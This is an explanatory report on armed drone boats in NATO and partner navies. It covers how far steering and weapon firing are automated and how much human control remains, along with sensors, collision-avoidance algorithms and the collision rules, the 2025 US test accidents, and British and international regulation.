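# Autonomy and Human Control of Weapons on Allied Armed Drone Boats

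## What armed drone boats are and which allied navies have them

A drone boat, which navies call an uncrewed surface vessel (USV), is a surface craft with no one aboard. A person steers it over a data link from shore or a ship, or its own software steers it for some or all of the trip. Navies have long used such boats as gunnery targets and to hunt mines. Israel put a machine gun on one in the 2000s, others later armed theirs with missiles, and several navies now want small boats packed with explosives that blow up when they hit a ship. The allied navies working in this field are those of NATO members and close US partners such as Israel and Singapore.

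An armed drone boat has one control chain for steering and another for firing its weapon, and engineers can automate each to a different degree. A boat might cross a busy harbour by itself while a sailor at a console controls all of its gun's movements. Another might need a pilot to steer it at all times but carry software that can launch a device at an intruder. When a press release describes a boat as "autonomous", readers usually have to read further to find out whether the word refers to the steering or the weapon.

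### Steering and firing

Steering a drone boat involves sensing its surroundings, choosing a route, and setting the throttle and rudder. Under remote control, a person elsewhere steers continuously over a communications link. For example, five of the Royal Navy's 7.2 m Rattler boats swarmed around the patrol ship HMS Tyne off Scotland while their pilots sat 500 miles away (Royal Navy, 2025). The Royal Navy's announcement calls the Rattlers autonomous, although these pilots were controlling them remotely.

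With waypoint navigation, a person sets a series of positions in advance and the boat travels from one to the next with nobody steering. A boat could circle an anchorage all night by following a route around four buoys, for example, but waypoint navigation alone would not make it give way to a ferry crossing its track. Army Recognition places the Rattler at about this level, reporting that it can run pre-programmed missions and accept a new task partway through, and that its developers have left AI-driven autonomy for later versions.

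Navigation autonomy means that software chooses the course and speed, including changes to avoid other vessels, and it does not involve weapons. On the same night-time circuit, a boat with this ability would detect the ferry on radar, slow down, pass behind it and rejoin its route with no one touching the controls.

Firing a weapon involves detecting an object, tracking it, identifying it, aiming the weapon, deciding to shoot and then releasing the weapon. Software can take over any of these steps and leave the rest to people.

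The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Patrol Boats Take Another Step Forward* (2022) reported that the Turkish firms Ares Shipyard and Meteksan had finished testing a remote-controlled .50-calibre machine gun on their boat ULAQ. This kind of gun sits on a remote weapon station, a stabilised, motorised mount with cameras, and a person aims and fires it from a console.

Two further terms describe what happens once software does more of the work:

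- **Human in the loop** means the weapon cannot fire until a person approves the engagement. A boat's camera might lock on to a speedboat and keep the gun trained on it, but there is no shot until a sailor ashore gives the order.
- **Human on the loop** means the system can engage by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A boat on guard against aerial drones might open fire on one without asking, with a supervisor holding the power to call it off.

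The similar terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the person is distracted, a weapon with an operator in the loop does not fire, while one with a supervisor on the loop does.

A British trial shows how one boat can combine remote and autonomous control. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the UK defence ministry, spent two weeks in Portland Harbour with a test boat called MAST-13, which had to detect a suspect craft and halt it without killing anyone. According to The Maritime Executive, the trial included a remotely operated long-range acoustic device, which is a very loud directional loudspeaker, and a system for physically stopping a vessel. Dstl's programme manager, Alasdair Gilchrist, said the team had also developed "algorithms to autonomously control and launch non-lethal effectors". (An effector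 is anything that acts on a target, from a loudspeaker to a missile.) Dstl had therefore automated launch by early 2022, though only for devices meant not to kill. In that statement, Gilchrist did not say whether a supervisor could have stopped a launch, so it is unclear whether the system had a human on the loop or no human control at all.

Automation can also cover only part of the firing chain. In November 2026 the Royal Navy awarded the Swedish company Saab a £15 million contract for radars for the navy's Kraken K3 Scout drone boats. In trials before the award, the system detected, tracked and classified aircraft while operating autonomously, according to Fox and Lion's *Saab wins £15m Royal Navy radar deal for drone boats* (2026). These are the first steps of an engagement, but the boat currently only observes and carries no weapon. Adding a weapon later would be easier than starting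 from nothing, and would raise the question of who approves the shot.

Explosive boats are a difficult case because steering and firing are not separate. A one-way attack boat attacks by running into something, so the person or software steering it in the last stretch is also firing the weapon. Navigation software that would be harmless on a patrol boat becomes part of the attack when it does that steering.

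### The boats and how far each has got

The last column gives the most advanced stage that public evidence supports at the start of December 2026. "Brochure" means a maker offers the boat and little else is known; "prototype" means a hull exists; "trial" means the boat has been to sea with a navy or its weapons have been tested; "in service" means a navy operates it. The stages for Seagull, Katana and Sancar are cautious readings of makers' material and older demonstrations.

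| Boat | Length | Weapon | Builder | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protector (Israel) | 9 m | Machine gun on a remote mount | Rafael | In service from the 2000s; Sea Knight is its replacement |
| Sea Knight (Israel) | 11 m | Missiles, machine guns, water cannon | Rafael | In service when last described; present numbers unclear |
| Seagull (Israel) | 12 m | Light torpedoes, remote gun | Elbit Systems | Trial |
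| Katana (Israel) | About 12 m | Remote gun and missiles offered | Israel Aerospace Industries | Brochure |
| ULAQ (Turkey) | 11 m | 12.7 mm gun or guided missiles | Ares, Meteksan | In service; Qatar has ordered it |
| Marlin (Turkey) | 15 m | Naval mines; other weapons offered | Sefine, Aselsan | In service; mine-laying added in 2026 |
| Sancar (Turkey) | 12 to 13 m | Remote gun | Havelsan, Yonca | Trial |
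| Tufan (Turkey) | 8 m | Explosive charge | Aselsan, Ares | Prototype, launched August 2026; 40 planned |
| Yaktu (Turkey) | 5.8 m | Explosive charge | STM, Yonca | Prototype, shown May 2026; 32 planned |
| K3 Scout (Britain) | 8.4 m | None known; 600 kg payload bay | Kraken | In service; first deployment pending |
| Rattler (Britain) | 7.2 m | None known | Group of small UK firms | In service for training |
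| MAST-13 (Britain) | 13 m | Non-lethal devices only | L3Harris | Trial, 2022 |
| Pacific 24 and Pacific 950 testbeds (Britain) | 7.8 m and 9.5 m | Remote gun shown on the 950 | BAE Systems | Prototype |
| Protector (Singapore) | 9 m | Machine gun on a remote mount | Rafael | In service from 2005; present use unclear |
| Magura V5 (Ukraine) | 5.5 m | Explosive charge; some carry anti-aircraft missiles | Ukrainian state programme | Used in combat |

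Ukraine is a US partner outside NATO. Its Magura is included because it is the clearest case of a partner's drone boat attacking an enemy, having rammed warships and fired missiles at aircraft. The other boats have patrolled, exercised or fired at practice targets, which is much less demanding than fighting an enemy that jams communications and shoots back.

### Israel and Singapore

The Israeli arms company Rafael developed the Protector, the oldest design covered here, in response to attacks such as the 2000 bombing of the destroyer USS Cole, in which a small boat full of explosives came alongside in port. The Protector was meant to be an expendable boat that could inspect suspicious craft before they got near a warship. It is a 9 m rigid inflatable with a closed, low superstructure, a camera and laser rangefinder, a loudspeaker and a stabilised machine gun. A commander and an operator,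 ashore or on a crewed ship, control both the boat and its gun remotely.

Singapore was early to deploy the type overseas, sending Protectors to the northern Gulf in 2005, where they operated for more than eight hours at a time. Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF) says the boat carries a full set of sensors, navigation equipment and weapons, and that Singaporean sailors ran it from landing ships during those security operations. The ministry also lists peace support and counter-piracy deployments. These records of past use do not establish that the boats are still on patrol in late 2026.

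Israel's successor to the Protector is the Sea Knight, a longer version with more fuel and a greater communications range. Zitun described the end of its trial period with the Israeli Navy's 916th Company in *First rocket launch from unmanned IDF navy vessel*. Its crew usually controlled it from a mobile caravan at the unit's base in Ashdod and could hand control to a ship for special operations. It could patrol for 12 hours and carried remotely controlled machine guns and a water cannon. According to Zitun, it was also the first operational boat of its kind able to fire missiles. The company had one Sea Knight and expected three more, with about 30 soldiers to run them.

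The article is good evidence that an armed boat went into operational use off Gaza, but it is several years old, so it is poor evidence of how many Israel runs today or how willing Israel is to use them. Elbit Systems and Israel Aerospace Industries each offer a competing boat of about 12 m. Elbit's Seagull is the more distinctive because Elbit designed it around hunting submarines and mines.

### Turkey

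Turkey has the widest range of armed types and the fastest-moving programme, so anything written about it a year ago is likely to be out of date. Its ULAQ boat was launched in February 2021 and hit a target with a guided missile that May. The machine-gun version, meant for guarding ports and naval bases, followed in January 2022. Qatar ordered the boat in 2024, and by mid-2026 the Turkish press reported that it was entering service in Turkey with a Turkish-made weapon. The builders also list versions with anti-ship missiles and torpedoes, but these are unproven until they have been test-fired.

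Marlin, a larger boat from Sefine Shipyard and the electronics company Aselsan, became able to lay Malaman naval mines in 2026 after a year of trials, as Σταύρου (2026), in *Marlin*, reported for the Greek defence site OnAlert. The usual terms for human control don't fit mines well, because a person can decide exactly where and when the boat lays one, but the mine later explodes without anyone deciding or supervising it.

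The bigger change is in explosive boats. *Turkey to buy 100 one-way explosive naval drones for swarm attacks* (Yaylali, 2026) reported that Turkey's top procurement committee decided in February to buy 100 of them from three teams. Aselsan with Ares are to supply 40, the state-linked firm STM with the Yonca shipyard 32, and the software company Havelsan with Sefine 32. The total is 104 rather than 100 because the navy plans to use the boats in swarms of four, so each team's share has to be a multiple of four. Tufan, the Aselsan boat, carries a charge equivalent to an Mk 82, a standard 500-pound aircraft bomb.

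Yaylali also writes that the boats in a swarm can share data and "autonomously allocate tasks during missions". Since the boats' only purpose is to attack targets, this may well mean that software chooses which boat attacks which ship. It could equally mean that software assigns other tasks, such as which boat scouts ahead. The published description does not make clear which is meant, and the difference matters a great deal for a weapon of this kind.

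As of December 2026, it is unclear whether any of the 100 boats Turkey is buying has reached an operational unit. Tufan was launched only in August, at the Teknofest technology festival, according to Ozberk (2026), in *TUFAN Kamikaze USV Launched at TEKNOFEST Mavi Vatan 2026*. Warsight's *Denizkurdu-I/2026* (2026) quotes the navy's commander, Admiral Ercüment Tatlıoğlu, telling journalists during a large exercise that the navy was bringing drone boats and one-way attack boats into its inventory while still testing tactics for using them together. At another exercise, off Antalya in October, an explosive-laden boat called Pirana made an attack run in front of the admiral, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Milli İnsansız Deniz Sistemleri Tatbikatı-2026'nın "Seçkin Gözlemci Günü" tamamlandı* (2026). Turkey has therefore shown that it can send such a boat at a target under exercise conditions.

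### Whether the British boats carry weapons

Britain has bought drone boats quickly but has been slow to arm them. The Royal Navy received 20 K3 Scouts in April 2026 under a £12.3 million programme called Project Beehive. The boats can reach 55 knots and cover 650 nautical miles at 25 knots. In November they went to the new 1st Autonomous Squadron, which also has "Rattler training vessels" (Allison, 2026, *Royal Navy commissions its first autonomous squadron*).

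The Rattler is therefore fairly clearly a boat for sailors to learn on. The Royal Navy (2026) described the K3 purchase as a proving ground for later technology that would also provide an immediate operational capability. General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, the head of the Navy, said in a speech covered by UK Defence Journal that marines would use the boats "for training and operations".

Neither statement identifies any weapon the K3 can fire. The best evidence comes from an interview in UK Defence Journal with Captain Adam Ballard, the officer responsible for Beehive. He said the boats would start with surveillance alone, then gain more sensors, and get effectors last, with each step waiting until the previous one had worked in real conditions. Later reports fit that order. *UK MoD plays down leak fears over China-linked K3 USV cameras* (Singsit, 2026) still called them surveillance vessels in August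 2026, and in November Ballard described the Saab radar as the programme's first major step in integrating complex payloads.

As of December 2026, probably no British drone boat in service carries a lethal weapon. This is inferred from the boats' roles and payloads, because the Navy has not explicitly described them as unarmed in its announcements. Their status could change quickly. Crews can swap the K3's payload module in about ninety minutes, and Mal Crease, the founder of Kraken, lists strike among the roles the boat can switch to. *Kraken to supply 20 USV K3 to the Royal Navy* (Molinelli, 2026) also includes anti-ship strike among the proposed uses, along with casualty evacuation. A proposed use still needs testing, but once the Navy had approved a weapon module, crews could fit it in an afternoon.

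The K3 carries graphics processors that run AI models onboard. Ballard said they were there to lighten the operators' load: "I'm not talking about a lethal autonomous weapon system." Asked whether an uncrewed boat legally counts as a warship, Ballard said there was no precedent and that the Navy was working it out.

The boats may leave home waters before anyone settles that. Dee's *Royal Navy and QinetiQ preparing Kraken K3 Scout USV for deployment* reported that in June 2026 a manager at the defence contractor QinetiQ said the company had been helping the Navy prepare K3s for the Strait of Hormuz. In November the first operational deployment was still some months off, according to a BBC report cited in Fox and Lion's *Royal Navy Commissions First Autonomous Boat Squadron* (2026). On 3 December, Singsit's *Royal Navy completes first shipboard launch and recovery of K3 USV* (2026) reported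 a more basic milestone, the Navy's first launch and recovery of a K3 by a warship.

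## How the boats steer themselves and avoid collisions

A drone boat with navigation autonomy repeats a cycle several times a second. It works out its own position, detects other vessels, estimates whether it will hit any of them, chooses a course and speed, and sets the throttle and rudder. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships and describes this common layout as guidance, navigation and control. An armed boat needs the same cycle as a survey boat or a small ferry, and the best public account of how it works comes from civilian researchers, who publish far more detail than navies do.

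### From sensors to rudder

A satellite receiver fixes the boat's position, usually to within a few metres, and a compass gives its heading. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and turning. The boat adds up these measurements to estimate its position between satellite fixes and for a while after an enemy jams the signal, although the error grows with time.

Finding other vessels is harder, and no single sensor does it well in all conditions. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, compared the usual ones:

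| Sensor | What it provides | Range | What degrades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | Detailed colour image | Medium | Rain, snow, haze, darkness, glare |
| Thermal camera | Image of heat, by day or night | Medium | Hot backgrounds, heavy rain |
| Ship transponder (AIS) | The other vessel's own report of its identity, position, course and speed | Long | Vessels that switch it off or send false data; radio interference |
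| S-band radar | Distance to 10–30 m, bearing to 1–2.3 degrees | Long | Echoes from waves, rain |
| X-band radar | Distance to 1–15 m, bearing to 0.5–1 degree | Long | Echoes from waves, rain, snow |
| Lidar (laser ranging) | 3D shape, accurate to about 2 cm in distance | Short to medium | Rain, snow, haze, strong light, reflections off water |

On a merchant shipping route, the automatic identification system (AIS) is a cheap way to locate most nearby vessels. It is much less useful to an armed boat, because a smuggler or hostile warship can switch off its transponder or broadcast a false position. Radar finds vessels that are not broadcasting, but an enemy can detect its transmissions. Cameras emit nothing for an enemy to detect, but they work poorly in fog and darkness.

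Small boats also have a poor vantage point. The horizon is only about 6 km away from a camera 3 m above the water, and waves can hide a small craft at much shorter distances. A radar with a bearing resolution of 1 degree can't separate two boats side by side at 3.6 nautical miles if they are less than about 115 m apart.

The software then has to merge the readings that come from the same vessel. A radar echo to the north-east, a dark shape in the camera image and a transponder report might all come from one fishing boat, or from two boats close together. For each vessel, the software keeps a track, which is a running estimate of its position, course and speed with a margin of error. If it wrongly merges two boats into one track, the drone boat may steer around the first and into the second. The software calculates course and speed by comparing positions over time, so a track is least reliable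 just after a vessel has appeared, which may be when it matters most on a fast boat.

The software uses the tracks to estimate how close each vessel will come and how soon. If one will come too close, the software picks a new course or speed and passes it to an autopilot, which controls the throttle and rudder. Good software allows for the time the boat takes to respond.

### What the collision rules require

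The 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, known as COLREGs, apply to every vessel on the high seas, including naval ones. These are the rules that matter most for steering software:

- Rule 2 (responsibility): complying with the rules does not excuse anyone from taking the precautions that ordinary seamen would take. A vessel may depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.
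- Rule 5 (look-out): a vessel must keep a proper look-out at all times, by sight, hearing and every other available means, so that it can make a full appraisal of the risk of collision.
- Rule 8 (avoiding action): the action must come in ample time and show good seamanship. Any change of course or speed should be large enough for the other vessel to notice, and the vessels must pass at a safe distance.
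- Rule 13 (overtaking): the overtaking vessel keeps clear.
- Rule 14 (head-on): two power-driven vessels that meet head-on each turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side (left).
- Rule 15 (crossing): when two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side gives way. If it can, it avoids crossing ahead of the other.
- Rule 16 (give-way vessel): it acts early and substantially.
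- Rule 17 (stand-on vessel, meaning the one with priority): it holds its course and speed. It may act once the other vessel is clearly failing to give way, and it must act once the other can no longer prevent a collision alone.

Rule 15 is fairly easy to program, because software can calculate from angles and speeds which vessel has the other on its starboard side. Rule 5 is much harder, because its drafters had in mind a person who hears a foghorn, notices a string of floats and works out that there is a net between them. Engineers can give a boat microphones and cameras, but they must still decide in advance which objects the software will recognise and what confidence level it must reach before it reacts. The rule sets no measurable standard for a "full appraisal", so testers have to invent one.

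Good seamanship in Rule 8 is a standard set by professional custom. A sailor might swing wide of a dinghy race long before any dinghy is on a collision course, because children in dinghies turn without warning. A program that reacts only to predicted collisions would keep heading towards the dinghies. Engineers can add a special case for dinghies, but nobody has a complete list of special cases.

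Even the simpler rules require programmers to choose numbers, because COLREGs give no angle at which an encounter counts as head-on. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, used 5 degrees either side of the bow and noted that other researchers had used 15. *Staying on Spec* (2026) uses 10. The choice affects what the boat does when, for example, a vessel approaches from 8 degrees off the port bow. With a 10-degree threshold, the encounter is head-on and the drone boat turns to starboard, while with a 5-degree threshold it is a crossing in which the drone boat has priority and holds its course.

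Engineers can remove such ambiguity by writing the rules in formal logic, which a computer can check against a boat's recorded track. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) does this for the three encounters in which the autonomous vessel gives way. Its formula requires that whenever an encounter persists, the boat carries out the right manoeuvre within a time limit *t* and is off the collision course within 2*t*. Engineers can test software against this formula, but they still have to choose *t*, and the formula omits the stand-on vessel's duty under Rule 17. That duty depends on judging when the other skipper has failed to act, which is probably the hardest part to formalise.

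COLREGs also describe encounters between only two vessels. In a crowded strait, a boat might have to hold its course for the ship on its port side and turn for the ship on its starboard side at once. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) extends the rules for pairs to any number of vessels, starting from the premise that Rule 2 puts avoiding a collision above strict compliance with the encounter rules.

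### A worked crossing

Suppose a drone boat is heading north at 30 knots (nautical miles per hour). Another vessel is 2 nautical miles to the east and 3 to the north, heading west at 20 knots. Measured east and north from the drone boat, the other vessel's position is **r** = (2, 3). Its velocity relative to the drone boat is **v** = (−20, 0) − (0, 30) = (−20, −30).

If neither vessel changes course or speed, these formulas give the time to the closest point of approach and the distance between them at that moment:

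time = −(**r** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**)

distance = | **r** + **v** × time |

Here **r** · **v** = (2 × −20) + (3 × −30) = −130, and **v** · **v** = 400 + 900 = 1,300. The time is therefore 130 / 1,300 = 0.1 hours, or 6 minutes. At that point the relative position is (2 − 2, 3 − 3) = (0, 0), so the vessels collide.

The other vessel is on the drone boat's starboard side, about 34 degrees off the bow, so the drone boat must give way under Rule 15. The table compares its options, assuming that it changes course or speed instantly and the other vessel keeps its course and speed.

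| Drone boat's action | Time to closest point | Miss distance | Where it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds course and speed | 6 minutes | 0 | Collision |
| Turns 30 degrees to starboard | 4.7 minutes | 1.2 nautical miles | Behind the other vessel |
| Turns 30 degrees to port | 7.5 minutes | 1.4 nautical miles | Ahead of the other vessel |
| Slows to 15 knots | 8.2 minutes | 1.2 nautical miles | Behind the other vessel |

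Avoidance software has to follow the collision rules as well as keep the vessels apart. Software that only maximised distance would choose the port turn, which gives the largest gap but takes the drone boat across the other vessel's bow. Rule 15 requires the drone boat to avoid this if it can. If the other skipper became nervous and turned to starboard, both vessels would be heading for the same patch of water.

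If the drone boat waits 3 minutes before turning to starboard, the miss distance falls to 0.6 miles. If it turns with 1 minute left, the distance is 0.2 miles, or about 370 m, before allowing for the time a real boat takes to turn.

### How software chooses a manoeuvre

In the velocity obstacle method, the software uses this geometry to find every combination of course and speed that would make the drone boat collide with a nearby vessel if that vessel held its course and speed. It then chooses from the remaining combinations. In the example, with a safety margin of half a mile, a drone boat doing 30 knots would have to rule out every course from about 11 degrees to port of north to 12 degrees to starboard.

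Patil and colleagues, who work at Texas A&M University and the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical standards for ships, built a version of this method that runs very quickly. Their software considers only vessels whose time and distance of closest approach fall below set limits. It draws a straight boundary along one side of each forbidden set, with COLREGs determining which side, and then finds the allowed velocity closest to the one the boat wanted:

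minimise ‖**v** − **v**ref‖, with **v** inside the allowed region

The software enlarges the sets of forbidden velocities to allow for errors in the other vessel's measured position and speed. It also treats shallow water as circular obstacles. In two examples, these circles blocked an extra area equal to 30 to 33% of the shoal's area, or 23 to 25% with a finer grid. If no velocity is safe, the boat slows to a stop.

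Patil and colleagues tested the method in two simulated encounters at 10 m/s (about 19 knots). In one, the simulated ship met a vessel head-on and came no closer than 552 m. In the other, it met one vessel head-on and another crossing from starboard, and the smallest separation was 597 m. The software took less than 6 of the 100 milliseconds available to choose each velocity, so computing power is not much of an obstacle, at least with so few vessels. Two simulations are thin evidence that the method is safe. The method is also in some tension with Rule 8, because a program that looks for the smallest safe change may produce a turn too slight for the other skipper to notice.

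Model predictive control works more like a chess program. The software simulates possible manoeuvres some way into the future, scores each one, starts on the best and then repeats the process. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-known version in which every candidate is a fixed change to the autopilot's course and speed. The program adds up seven penalties for each candidate. One is for collision risk, two concern compliance with COLREGs, and four are for departures from the planned course and speed and changes from the previous command. The boat follows the candidate with the lowest total for 5 seconds before the program runs again.

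The weights on these costs determine the boat's behaviour. If the weight on collision is too low, the boat passes too close to other vessels, and if it is too high, the boat may swerve for every distant ship. An engineer can look up which cost ruled out a given manoeuvre, and the Norwegian researchers used this to show human supervisors why the program selected its plan over an alternative.

Four experienced deck officers then watched simulations of an 8 m boat capable of 34 knots, similar in size, though not in top speed, to a small naval drone boat. Each officer accepted or declined the program's plan in four encounters. They accepted it in 12 of the 16 cases, including all eight that involved a single other vessel. In an encounter with two oncoming vessels, three of the four officers declined the plan because they wanted to talk to the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that broke one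 of the COLREGs.

This is a small study, and the simulation was easier than real conditions because the program knew the exact position of every vessel. The refusals are still interesting because ships do sort out awkward meetings by radio, and an uncrewed boat can do that only if an operator ashore speaks for it or its software can negotiate.

Another approach is to predict how the other vessel will share the work of avoiding a collision. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) describes a planner that did this in ten head-on and ten crossing encounters between two vessels, with no collisions or rule violations. In the head-on encounters, each vessel planned half the manoeuvre and predicted that the other would do the rest. In the crossings, the give-way vessel planned to do most of it. Both vessels ran the same planner,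 so cooperation was a reasonable assumption. A hostile speedboat or a distracted fisherman would not cooperate in this way.

A control barrier function is meant for exactly that case. It works as a safety filter between the main navigation software and the engines, and changes a command only when the command would be dangerous. Paine, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, defined a safety value *h* for each pair of vessels:

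*h* = (distance between them)² − (safety radius)²

The value *h* is positive outside the safety radius and zero on its edge. The filter limits how fast *h* can fall to a rate proportional to *h*, so a boat may approach quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets near. With the researchers' safety radius of 15 m, two vessels 30 m apart could close at up to about 11 m/s. The limit drops to about 4.4 m/s at 20 m, about 1 m/s at 16 m, and zero at 15 m. The filter assumes the other vessel will make the worst possible move, then finds the throttle and rudder settings closest to the original command that still satisfy the limit.

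The MIT-led team tested it with boats that started on opposite sides of a 64 m circle and all crossed at once. They ran 100,000 simulated encounters for each setup, counting an approach within 10 m as a near miss and one within 3 m as a collision.

| Software | Collisions | Near misses | Extra time per crossing | Extra distance per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLREGs behaviours only | 34 | 929 | 22% | 3.6% |
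| Safety filter only | 0 | 174 | 24% | 25% |
| Both together | 0 | 13 | 21% | 5.4% |

The combination clearly performed best. The filter prevented collisions, and the COLREGs behaviours stopped the boats from taking long detours. Paine and colleagues then tested three different drone boats on the water with a small boat whose human driver sometimes deliberately ignored the rules and tried to go straight across. The drone boats completed several rounds in about an hour without hitting anything.

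These boats moved at 1 to 2 m/s, or roughly 2 to 4 knots. The theory requires that each boat know where the others are and be able to move out of the way at least as fast as they approach. The vessels in the worked crossing close at 36 knots. With the MIT settings, the filter would begin to intervene when they were roughly 40 m apart, about two seconds before impact. Engineers could enlarge the safety radius for faster boats, but they would also need to account for momentum, which the model leaves out. The method looks promising for harbour patrols and swarms that move slowly in formation, but these tests don't show whether it works at 40 knots in a rough sea.

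None of these experiments used an armed boat or the software fitted to one, so they are poor evidence of how well Seagull, Katana, ULAQ, Marlin or K3 Scout avoids collisions, or how well Nautomate, BAE Systems' control system for drone boats, does. No one can judge a maker's statement that a boat "complies with COLREGs" without the kind of detail these researchers gave, such as which rules the software covers, how fast the boat was going in tests, how many other vessels it faced at once and whether their skippers cooperated.

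Kraken Technology Group, which makes the K3 Scout, told a parliamentary committee in July 2026 that British approvals usually confine trials to short distances and small areas near the shore. The company said this was too restrictive to test autonomous boats at the limit of their abilities. Kraken may have done more demanding work abroad or on private ranges, but its complaint suggests that high-speed autonomous trials in ordinary British waters have been limited.

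### The 2025 accidents

The best public record of drone boat failures comes from the United States. In July 2025 the US Navy ran a test off California to demonstrate its leading autonomous boats. According to Reuters, one of them stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water.

The boats came from two rival US companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the drifting boat from its appearance as a Saronic Corsair and the boat that hit it as BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC). BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs by then, and strike is one of the craft's listed missions.

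A few weeks earlier, on 23 June, a support boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat in a separate Navy test when the drone boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water but was unhurt. The Maritime Executive attributed the acceleration to someone accidentally sending a command that turned on the engine.

Reuters attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Its source was one anonymous person with direct knowledge of the events, and the Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The explanation is therefore best treated as a credible early account, not as the result of an investigation.

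The account is still plausible, because one company often builds the boat and another writes the software that steers it, so commands have to pass between the two systems. Each system can work properly in its own tests, but one may be set to run the engine while the other is set to stop it. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. Reuters did not report that L3Harris software was steering either boat in the collision, and the pause alone does not prove that it was at fault.

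The July collision should have been geometrically easy to avoid, since any of the methods above would find a way around a stationary boat in open water. The moving boat may have failed to detect the other one, or its avoidance software may have been off or unable to pass commands to the engine. It isn't clear from the published accounts which of these happened. The collision does show a weakness in having a boat stop when something goes wrong, because a stopped boat depends on other vessels to avoid it.

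### Who approves the boats as safe

In Britain, the Defence Maritime Regulator, the defence ministry's own safety regulator for shipping, sets the rules for naval drone boats. According to its *DSA03 DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems*, the regulations apply once a craft counts as Ministry of Defence (MOD) shipping and is classified as an autonomous vessel. The Registrar of MOD Shipping decides the category when the craft joins the Defence Shipping Register.

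The government is still working on this framework. In *Navy*, a written answer to Parliament, defence minister Luke Pollard (2025) said the regulator would present several options for maritime autonomy by April 2026, all of which would use the Royal Navy's special legal freedoms. In February 2026 the MOD also opened a wider review of its rules for uncrewed systems, UK Defence Journal reported. By September, Allison (2026), in *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress*, was quoting Pollard as saying that work on the regulatory and classification framework "continues", with no completion date. Meanwhile, all of the Royal Navy's autonomous vessels run under existing defence maritime regulations, according to Pollard.

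Boats that still belong to their makers generally need approval from the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the civilian regulator. Pollard (2025), in *Unmanned Marine Systems*, said that a substantial number of uncrewed systems already operate under the agency's certification, including its code for workboats. But a company with a prototype may not have a certificate yet. Kraken said it had none when the MOD invited it to an exercise, so it could not run its boat in the empty waters at the trial site. It could not use the defence register either, because the MOD did not own the boat. Instead, the company put its control equipment in North Devon and ran the boat in the Solent, one of Britain's busiest stretches of water.

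The trade association SMI similarly complained that naval drone boat projects had needed full commercial certification before sea trials, even in controlled waters, and that this added months. SMI and Kraken have a commercial interest in lighter rules, and the towing accident is a good reason to check a boat before people work alongside it. Still, rules that move a trial from empty water to crowded water are hard to defend on safety grounds.

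Kraken Technology Group also wants regulators to approve a class of identical boats at once, because its factory is meant to build up to 1,000 a year and the current process certifies them one by one. Class approval makes sense for hulls and engines, but less clearly for steering software, because an update could change how every boat in the class gives way to other vessels. Regulators would probably need a rule about which updates require new tests.

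Israel and Turkey also have to settle such questions nationally, because the new international code for autonomous ships does not cover naval craft. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect on a voluntary basis on 1 July. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. Most small drone boats would fall outside it anyway. The code applies to cargo ships, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the lower limit as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume. Boats of 6 to 15 m are far below that. The IMO has invited governments to apply the code to smaller autonomous ships where practicable, but warships remain excluded.

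A navy could still borrow from the code. Under the code, autonomous navigation systems should have a way to avoid collisions in accordance with COLREGs, and any avoiding action should not create another intolerable risk. People should also be able to override the system immediately, using a simple control that is independent of it. Such a control would be useful when a boat under tow starts its own engine.

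The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). That version will probably also exclude naval craft, because it will come under the Safety of Life at Sea convention, which does not generally apply to warships.

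## Remote operators and the links they depend on

An emergency override works only if someone is watching the boat and the command reaches it. Most of the boats covered here have two remote operators, one to steer and one to run the cameras, sonar or weapons. They may work from a warship's operations room, a building ashore or a shipping container on a beach, and they get all their information about the boat by radio or satellite.

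### Two consoles

Defense Update's *The Human Aspect of Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, written by the drone boat programme manager Elad Gilat, compares a drone boat's two operators to the pilot and weapons operator of a fighter jet. The boat operator, a kind of skipper, has a map, a radar picture, live video and transponder reports, and controls the steering, engines, pumps and fire extinguishers. The payload operator's console shows where the weapon is pointing and the video from its camera. The boat console usually stays the same for a given type of boat, while the payload console changes with the mission.

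| Boat | Where the operators sit | Division of work | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protector | Ashore or on a ship | Boat console and mission console | Radio, roughly to the horizon |
| ULAQ | Mobile station on a vehicle or ship, or fixed site ashore | Vessel console and payload console | Encrypted radio |
| Marlin | Portable container | One station covers both; split between people unclear | Radio, 4G phone network or satellite |
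| Seagull | Mother ship, headquarters or vehicle | Boat operator and sonar operator in one demonstration | Radio or satellite |
| Rattler | Laptops, ashore or afloat | Pilot and systems operator | Unclear |
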